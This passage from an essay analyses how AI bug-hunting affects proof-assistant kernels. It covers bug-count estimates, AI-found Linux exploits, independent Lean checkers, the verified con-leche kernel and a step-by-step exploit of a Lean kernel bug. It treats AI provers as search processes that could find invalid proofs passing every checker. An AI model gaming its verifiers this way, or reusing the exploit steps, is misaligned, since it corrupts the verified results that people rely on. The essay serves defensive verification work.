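Bug fixes also make Good–Turing estimates unreliable. The method estimates the chance that the next discovery will be a new bug from the share of discoveries whose bug was found only once. Public accounts credit each of Lean's eight summer bugs to a single finder, so the estimate is 100%. But the developers repaired most of the bugs within days, which left other people little time to find them.

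Compiler testing gives a slightly better figure. Of the 66 bugs reported using LegoFuzz, eight were duplicates of bugs that others had found at about the same time. If the searches were independent, the others had found about 12% of the unfixed bugs that LegoFuzz could reach.

### What a stronger searcher finds

When Böhme and Falk asked security researchers on Twitter about their results, several replied that fuzzers should be improved, since adding machines was so expensive. One pointed out that a bug's difficulty depends on the fuzzer. A fuzzer that uses the grammar of its inputs may reach code with a tiny fraction of the computing power that a cruder one needs. In the example of the kernel with ten bugs, this would be like raising the last bug's chance from one in a trillion to one in a million, a change that could not have been predicted from the first fuzzer's flat curve.

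After decades of use, many security audits and years of large-scale fuzzing, the Linux kernel still had hundreds of vulnerabilities that would let someone with limited access to a computer take full control of it. (This kernel is the core of an operating system, not a proof checker.) In one run, described in OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root*, language-model agents validated 948 of them for $1.2 million.

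Radar Digital's *OpenAI generates 948 root exploits on Linux for US$ 1.2 million* (2026) compares this with an earlier run.

| | July 2026 | October 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model | GPT-5.6 Sol | Unreleased cybersecurity model |
| Distinct vulnerabilities | 166 | 948 |
| Cost | $513,690 | $1.21 million |
| Cost per vulnerability | about $3,100 | $1,279 |

The October run cost 2.4 times as much, so part of the increase may reflect more searching. But a random search that doubles its inputs will on average find at most twice as many bugs, since some of the new inputs hit bugs it has already found. At that maximum rate, spending 2.4 times as much in July would have found about 390 vulnerabilities. The stronger model is the most likely explanation for the remaining vulnerabilities, which number more than 550, though OpenAI may also have improved the software around it. In the three months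 between the runs, developers fixed vulnerabilities but also added new code.

The cost per vulnerability also fell by more than half. If the searcher stays the same, each new bug should cost more than the last, so the fall suggests that the new model was finding a new supply of bugs that were easy for it.

The October figures also give a rough idea of how many vulnerabilities were left. According to Radar Digital, the agents produced 1,169 working exploits, which OpenAI reduced to 948 distinct vulnerabilities. Only 221 exploits were repeats, so at least 727 of the vulnerabilities had exactly one exploit. If we treat each exploit as an individual and each vulnerability as a species, the Good–Turing estimate is that at least 62% (727/1,169) of the system's next exploits would have hit a new vulnerability. Chao1, another species estimator, suggests that the same system could reach over 2,100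 vulnerabilities in all.

These two estimates could easily be too high, because the formulas assume random sampling and the agents divided the work. If the system sent agents to different parts of the code, or discarded duplicates before building exploits, repeats would be rare even if few vulnerabilities were left. But there is no sign in the figures that the search was running out of vulnerabilities to find.

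Counts from the Linux project are consistent with this. TechSpot (2026) reports that each Linux kernel release used to fix about 500 known vulnerabilities and now fixes nearly 2,000, an increase driven by discoveries from several companies' AI systems. Some of the bugs had survived for more than two decades. InfoQ (2026) describes five confirmed Linux vulnerabilities that the researcher Nicholas Carlini found with Claude, one of which was 23 years old. When Anthropic described an earlier model's work, the oldest bug it had found was a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

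Two other comparisons test different models on the same target. The security company Xint had AI models search for a critical bug in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. Xint's *The falling cost of a hack* reports that the best earlier model ran for 25 hours, at a cost of $350, without finding it. A later model found it for $43 in July 2026, and by September one had found it in 13 minutes for $4.24. Xint sells this kind of testing, and one bug may not be typical, but the estimates above couldn't have predicted such a drop from the failed search.

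*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the outside evaluator Irregular, covers more targets. Irregular had two OpenAI models attack real software and hardware in which it had planted no vulnerabilities.

| Difficulty of the challenge | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

The newer model did much better at every level except the top one, where neither model succeeded. Even a much stronger searcher has a limit, and testers can find that limit only by using a searcher that goes beyond it. The failures at the top level don't show that those targets are secure.

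Different AI systems also searched Lean's kernel in 2026. Stérin's agents found no proof of False in it in March, but OpenAI's models found six soundness bugs in the summer. Applying the rule of three to the March search would have given a low failure rate for Claude Opus 4.6 with Stérin's tips, but that rate would not have predicted what a stronger model would find.

### Could anyone exhaust a small kernel?

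Linux has about 40 million lines of code and gains more every day, so its bugs are unlikely to run out soon. Proof-assistant kernels are thousands of times smaller. OpenAI's October run cost about three cents per line of Linux. Spending the same total on a 10,000-line kernel would come to about $120 per line. An AI agent can also read a whole kernel of that size in one session, and repeat this hundreds of times with different instructions.

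A small kernel may also escape the exponential growth in search effort that Böhme and Falk found. Their rule requires many bugs of very different difficulty, so that each doubling of effort brings a new one within reach. They point out that it fails if only one bug is left. The chance of finding that bug then grows almost in proportion to the effort, until success becomes likely. For example, if an input triggers the last bug with probability 10^-10, a search of 10^9 inputs has about a 10% chance of finding it. The chance rises to 18% with twice as many inputs, 63% with 10^10, and over 99% with 5 × 10^10.

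A heavy search might well find every bug in HOL Light's kernel. The earlier estimate was between 0.13 and 1.3 bugs in its 669 lines. Even at the worse rate of BCF's checker, which had 13 known bugs in about 5,500 lines, the kernel would have fewer than two. But from the outside, a search that had found every bug would look the same as a search that had missed one that was very hard to find.

Lean and Rocq have larger kernels, and their bugs often involve several parts at once. The equality-test bug in Lean, for example, came from three pieces of code that each seemed reasonable alone. A kernel with 100 functions has 4,950 pairs of functions and 161,700 groups of three. If an agent could examine each group for a dollar (an invented price), examining all the groups of three would cost about a seventh of what OpenAI spent on Linux, and all the groups of four would cost $3.9 million. So we could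 afford to search a kernel's interactions systematically up to a point, but not an operating system's.

An agent that goes through every group once can still miss errors. Philipp's validator had passed its own checks each time an independent review found another flaw in it. Agents that run on the same model may keep missing the same thing, and a hundred more runs would mainly confirm what they have already found.

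The trusted code is also larger than the kernel's own source, as the reference-counter bug and the faults in old versions of GMP showed. A tester who had finished searching the kernel's source would still have to search the runtime, GMP and the compiler that turns them all into machine code, and compiler fuzzers are still finding miscompilations.

Developers also keep adding new code. The Lean Language Reference lists 159 changes in version 4.34.0. The few that touched the kernel probably made it safer, but they also added code that no earlier search had covered, so any earlier estimate of the remaining bugs was partly out of date.

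The bugs that a fixed kind of searcher can find in a fixed version of a small kernel very probably can run out, at a price that a large AI company could easily pay. A better searcher might still find more. Only a proof that the kernel is correct could cover inputs that no searcher has tried.

Lean may already be partway to running out of soundness bugs. Fewer known bugs date from after August 2026, even though stronger models appeared that autumn. The decline could mean that the kernel is running short of bugs or that people turned their attention elsewhere. We can't tell which from a bug count without a record of how much searching went on.

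Researchers could get better evidence by restoring the eight summer bugs in a private copy of the current kernel and giving it to an agent that had never seen the release notes. If the agent found seven of the eight and nothing else, it would probably have caught most other bugs of similar difficulty too, so few of those would be likely to remain. If it found only two, its failure to find any new bugs would mean little. The experiment would still have the weakness of any capture–recapture estimate, because the restored bugs are ones that some searcher has already found.

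## Which defences still hold when the prover is a search process?

No one can guarantee that a kernel has no soundness bugs, so people who receive proofs from an AI system often run them through an external checker too. An honest user's mistake would pass both programs only by accident, but a search process can keep trying until it finds an invalid proof that both accept. The value of the extra check therefore depends on how much rarer such proofs are than invalid proofs that the kernel alone accepts.

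Suppose the kernel wrongly accepts one attempt in 100,000, and so does the external checker. If the two programs fail independently, both wrongly accept only one attempt in 10 billion. But if a tenth of the invalid proofs that the kernel accepts also pass the external checker, perhaps because both programmers misunderstood the same rule, then both wrongly accept one attempt in a million. The search then needs only a ten-thousandth as many attempts to get an invalid proof past both.

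In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities worked from the same specification to write 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Knight and Leveson ran every version on a million random inputs. Most versions were very reliable, and six never failed. But at least two versions failed on 1,255 of the inputs, far more than independent failures would explain. Some inputs were harder to handle, and people working separately got the same ones wrong.

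### Thirty-six checkers and a shared mistake

Lean's checkers show the same pattern. In November 2026, Lean Kernel Arena had results for 36 of them on 97 invalid proofs. Nine checkers accepted at least one of these proofs, making 29 mistakes in total. Six of the nine accepted the same proof, a test of nested inductive types. If the 29 mistakes had been spread across the 97 proofs at random, the chance of any proof being accepted six times would be below one in 10,000.

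Judging by their names, two of those six checkers are versions of nanoclo and two are versions of metalean. If we count each family once, four families made the same mistake, which would still happen by chance only about 1% of the time. Nested inductive types account for 16 of the 29 wrong acceptances, and Lean's own kernel had trouble with them too. One metalean version accepts the test based on the false Collatz disproof.

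Checkers may also share mistakes because they have no separate specification to follow. In a February 2026 thread on Lean's discussion forum, Joachim Breitner asked whether the specification was "simply the official kernel", including its odd corner cases. The checker nanoda had accepted a theorem whose statement was not a proposition. This was harmless, but Breitner thought nanoda should reject such theorems because the official kernel does. Nanoda's author, Chris Bailey, added the check. Matching the official kernel makes checkers easier to compare, but they may also copy its errors.

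The checker lean4lean had the same bug that the Collatz disproof exploited, a missing check. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "lean4lean"* describes it as "not really an independent implementation", because its code derives directly from the official kernel's.

### How one proof fooled both Lean's kernel and nanoda

Nanoda did much better. Of the eight soundness bugs that people and AI systems found in Lean's kernel in the summer of 2026, only #14807 also let a false proof through an up-to-date nanoda. One in eight is encouraging, but the sample is small, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.3% to 53%.

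The bug concerned the rule that nobody may extract data from a proof. Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "proj-of-subst-prop"* explains an exploit, which works roughly like this:

1. The attacker builds three truth values, a, b and c. The kernel's equality test finds that a equals b and that b equals c, but fails to find that a equals c.
2. The kernel treats "a = b" and "a = c" as the same statement, because it finds b and c equal. It therefore accepts a proof of either statement where the other is required.
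3. The attacker defines a type that holds a truth value and depends on a proof of "a = b". A calculation on that proof determines whether the type is a proposition. For an assumed proof of "a = b", the result is "proposition", so the kernel accepts the type as one.
4. The attacker then supplies a proof of "a = c". The calculation gets stuck, the kernel concludes that the type is not a proposition, and the attacker can read the truth value.

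All proofs of a proposition count as equal, so a proof that holds "true" equals a proof that holds "false". Extracting the two values then gives true = false. The attack doesn't depend on the order of earlier equality tests, so removing the kernel's faulty cache would not have stopped it.

OpenAI's models also produced a version that extracts the data through the type's elimination rule. In Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "rec-of-subst-prop"*, the checker still-nanoda rejects this version but accepts the one above. Lean's old kernel accepts both. Two checkers can therefore share a bug but not every exploit of it, though a search process can try one exploit after another.

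Nanoda had correctly handled a similar case by rejecting the proof in Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "proj-of-imax-prop"*. That test covers a bug in which the official kernel failed to recognize a proposition because its universe level appeared in an unsimplified form.

Even when both checkers have bugs, an attacker usually can't get past them by putting two separate exploits in one file. The declaration that exploits Lean's kernel is invalid, so nanoda should reject it, and Lean's kernel should likewise reject the one that exploits nanoda. The Collatz disproof got around this by putting its nanoda exploit in a place that Lean's kernel never inspected. Most pairs of bugs probably can't be combined this way, so an external checker can make a search much harder even if it has bugs itself.

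Users need an up-to-date version. According to de Moura, Lean's public site for judging submitted proofs now runs nanoda by default, and the developers track its updates daily.

### Paulson's spare car

Paulson doubts that external checkers are worth the trouble. After the Collatz disproof, he compared storing proof terms to towing a spare car in case of a breakdown. In his analogy, the car does break down, the spare doesn't work either, and the weight of the spare caused the breakdown. He objects partly to the memory that proof terms use, but mainly to the large kernels that systems with proof terms seem to need. He recommends HOL Light and HOL4, or Candle, which he calls "the ultimate".

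De Moura, by contrast, thinks separate checking still works, because the Collatz attack needed two distinct bugs in two programs. He also considers isolation one of the main advantages of proof terms, since the kernel can check a proof in its own process without relying on the program that built it.

The disagreement is partly about what counts as catching an error. De Moura writes that nanoda "caught" all six programming errors that OpenAI's Daniel Selsam first reported. But Selsam and the AI had already found those errors, so nanoda's rejections show only that it would have protected someone who received such a proof. Paulson was asking for a case where an external checker revealed an error that a kernel had missed. Coq's checker did so in 2014, but no similar case is publicly known for Lean.

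This is weak evidence against external checkers, because they can catch a false proof only if somebody submits one. Until 2026, hardly anyone produced proofs that exploited bugs in Lean's kernel.

Paulson has the better argument about kernel size, since nested inductive types have caused problems in several checkers. But a system can keep proof terms without putting such features in its kernel. Isabelle, for example, can record them if a user asks.

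De Moura has the better argument about untrusted provers. An exported Lean proof is just data, so it can't tamper with the kernel as Mark Adams's OCaml script did in HOL Light. Stored terms also make it easier to recover from a kernel bug, because maintainers can recheck them with a corrected kernel. Without them, maintainers have to rerun every proof script, including any slow searches its tactics perform.

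Running a second proof checker takes fairly little compute. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "nanoda"* reports that nanoda checks Mathlib in about half the processor time of the official kernel and with 40% less memory.

### Kernels with a proof

Since version 4.35.0 (October 2026), Lean has included a command, `lake check --paranoid`, that exports a project and rechecks it with several kernels inside a sandbox. De Moura describes five kernels, along with a build of the official kernel that stops when it detects memory corruption. The table shows what they have in common.

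| Kernel | Checking code | Runs on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Official | Original C++ code | Lean's runtime |
| lean4lean | Derived from the official kernel | Lean's runtime |
| nanoda | Written separately | Rust |
| con-leche | Written in Lean, with a consistency proof | Lean's runtime |
| con-ron | Translated from con-leche | Rust |

Claude wrote con-leche and its proof under Breitner's "heavy supervision". The proof shows that every set of declarations con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, where each type corresponds to a set and every theorem is true. False corresponds to the empty set, so no accepted declaration can prove it. This covers every possible input, including those no fuzzer or AI agent has tried. If the proof's assumptions hold, no searcher, however strong, can find a mistake in con-leche's checking algorithm that lets it prove False.

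One assumption is that the set theory used in the model is consistent. Some assumption like this is unavoidable, because Gödel showed that a consistent system as strong as Lean's can't prove its own consistency.

We also have to trust Lean's official kernel, which checked con-leche's proof. An AI wrote the proof, so it could in principle exploit a bug in that kernel. Other checkers can examine the proof too. Lean Kernel Arena's tests include a 669 MB export of con-leche, presumably with the consistency proof. Both nanoda and lean4lean accept this export, so a false proof would have to pass all three checkers.

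The consistency proof doesn't guarantee that con-leche will accept every valid proof. In the arena, con-leche declined nine of 247 tests, including a large valid one about Cedar, Amazon's language for access rules. Declining is safe, but anyone who needs a verdict on such a project has to use another kernel.

Con-leche's proof covers its Lean code, but the computer runs a compiled version on Lean's runtime. To guard against compiler and runtime errors, Breitner had an AI translate con-leche into Rust. He then used Aeneas, a tool for verifying Rust code in Lean, to prove that the translation, con-ron, follows con-leche's checking algorithm. De Moura thinks any remaining soundness bugs in con-leche are most likely in Lean's compiler or runtime, including its library for large numbers, and that Rust is very unlikely to share them.

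That is reasonable, but both kernels may still depend on LLVM. Rust normally compiles through it, and Lean's releases have used Clang, LLVM's C compiler. A bug in LLVM could miscompile both kernels, though an attacker would need a single proof that exploited the resulting errors in two different programs.

De Moura expects Mario Carneiro to finish verifying lean4lean within a few months. Because lean4lean follows the official kernel closely, trying to prove it correct may also expose any mistakes left in the official code.

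### Where the remaining errors are

CompCert, the verified C compiler, failed only outside the part its proof covered. The same was true of lean-zip, the compression library that a Claude agent fuzzed in April 2026. Ten AI agents had written it and proved it correct in Lean. Their main theorem is that compressing up to a gigabyte of data and then decompressing it returns the original.

In the experiment described on kirancodes.me, Claude received lean-zip's code without its theorems and documentation, in case it gave up on code that it knew had a proof. Claude ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours and wrote 48 test files modelled on known vulnerabilities in zlib, the standard compression library. In 105 million runs, it found no memory errors in the verified code. By the rule of three, we can be 95% confident that fewer than one in 35 million inputs from the same fuzzers would cause one.

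Both bugs that Claude did find were outside the proofs. One was the buffer overflow in Lean's runtime. To create an array of n bytes, the runtime requests n + 24 bytes of memory. If n is the largest 64-bit number, the sum wraps around to 23, and the program may then copy a whole file into a 23-byte space. A ZIP file of only 156 bytes could trigger this. The other bug was in lean-zip's archive reader, which the agents had proved nothing about. If the size recorded in a ZIP file was several exabytes, the reader tried to allocate that much memory and crashed.

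Con-leche depends on the same runtime and on compiled code matching its logical definition. Trail of Bits found a mismatch in the string function behind the firm's short "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem. The axiom report exposed that proof, but it couldn't expose the same kind of error inside con-leche, because the whole kernel is a compiled program. If con-leche called a function with such a mismatch, its consistency proof would apply to the function's logical definition, while the computer ran code that behaved differently. Nothing suggests that it does, but con-ron is useful because it doesn't run Lean's compiled code.

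Arithmetic needs a second implementation too. According to Lean's August release notes, old versions of the GMP library could cause unsound results, which independent kernels that don't use GMP will catch.

### The cost of checking everything again

Lean's developers released kernel soundness fixes on four dates between 22 July and 21 August 2026. After each fix, a careful maintainer would recheck every old proof, including those in other people's libraries. Openwall's advisory on the Collatz bug compares a malicious dependency to a software supply-chain attack, because projects that build on it may inherit false theorems.

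Running all six checkers on Mathlib takes only about 2.5 hours of processor time, if the hardened build is as fast as the ordinary one. Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "mathlib"* lists under 10 minutes for con-ron, 16 for nanoda, 17 for con-leche, 34 for the official kernel and 40 for lean4lean. The table scales up the total time, the size of Mathlib's exported file and the official kernel's memory use in proportion to lines of code.

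| Library | Lines | Processor time for six checks | Exported file | Memory for the official kernel |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mathlib | 2.5 million | 2.5 hours | 5.9 GB | 9.9 GB |
| Anthropic's Fermat proof | 13 million | 13 hours | 31 GB | 51 GB |
| General Courtade–Kumar theorem | 50 million | 50 hours | 118 GB | 198 GB |
| Proposed library | 1 billion | 1,000 hours | 2.4 TB | 4 TB |

These figures are rough, since AI-written proofs may take more or less work per line than Mathlib's. But they suggest memory is a bigger obstacle than processor time. A thousand hours would cost $50 at five cents an hour, but few machines have four terabytes of memory. De Moura says the current approach won't scale to libraries this large. He wants a more compact export format and incremental checking, which would recheck only what had changed.

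Incremental checking would help with daily work, but after a soundness fix even the unchanged proofs need rechecking, because the faulty kernel accepted them.

Extra kernels also raise false alarms. The arena includes a large valid proof about the Navier–Stokes and Euler equations of fluid flow, and lean4lean rejects it. Someone has to investigate each such disagreement. If maintainers get used to ignoring one checker's rejections, an attacker no longer needs a proof that passes that checker.

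### Searching before the attackers do

Developers can also run an AI bug hunt on each new version before releasing it. Once they fix a bug, no later search can exploit it, including by provers that would have found it during training. OpenAI paid about $1,300 for each Linux vulnerability it found in October 2026. At that price, finding eight bugs in a proof assistant's kernel would cost about $10,000, though the last bugs in a small kernel would probably cost far more than the first.

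A proof of False that every kernel in `lake check --paranoid` accepts would be the most valuable find, because it would defeat Lean's strictest check. If con-leche accepted a proof of False, the fault would have to be in its compiler, its runtime or an assumption in its own correctness proof. Bug hunters should therefore spend much of their effort on those parts, which have had less attention than the kernel.

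Arthur Adjedj is redesigning parts of the official kernel, and Breitner is making the same changes to con-leche and repairing its proof as he goes. If a change introduces an inconsistency, Breitner should be unable to complete the proof. This protects against design mistakes, but a programming error that exists only in the official C++ version would still need a bug hunt or another kernel to expose it.

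For these hunts, the developers need models at least as strong as the provers whose work Lean will check.
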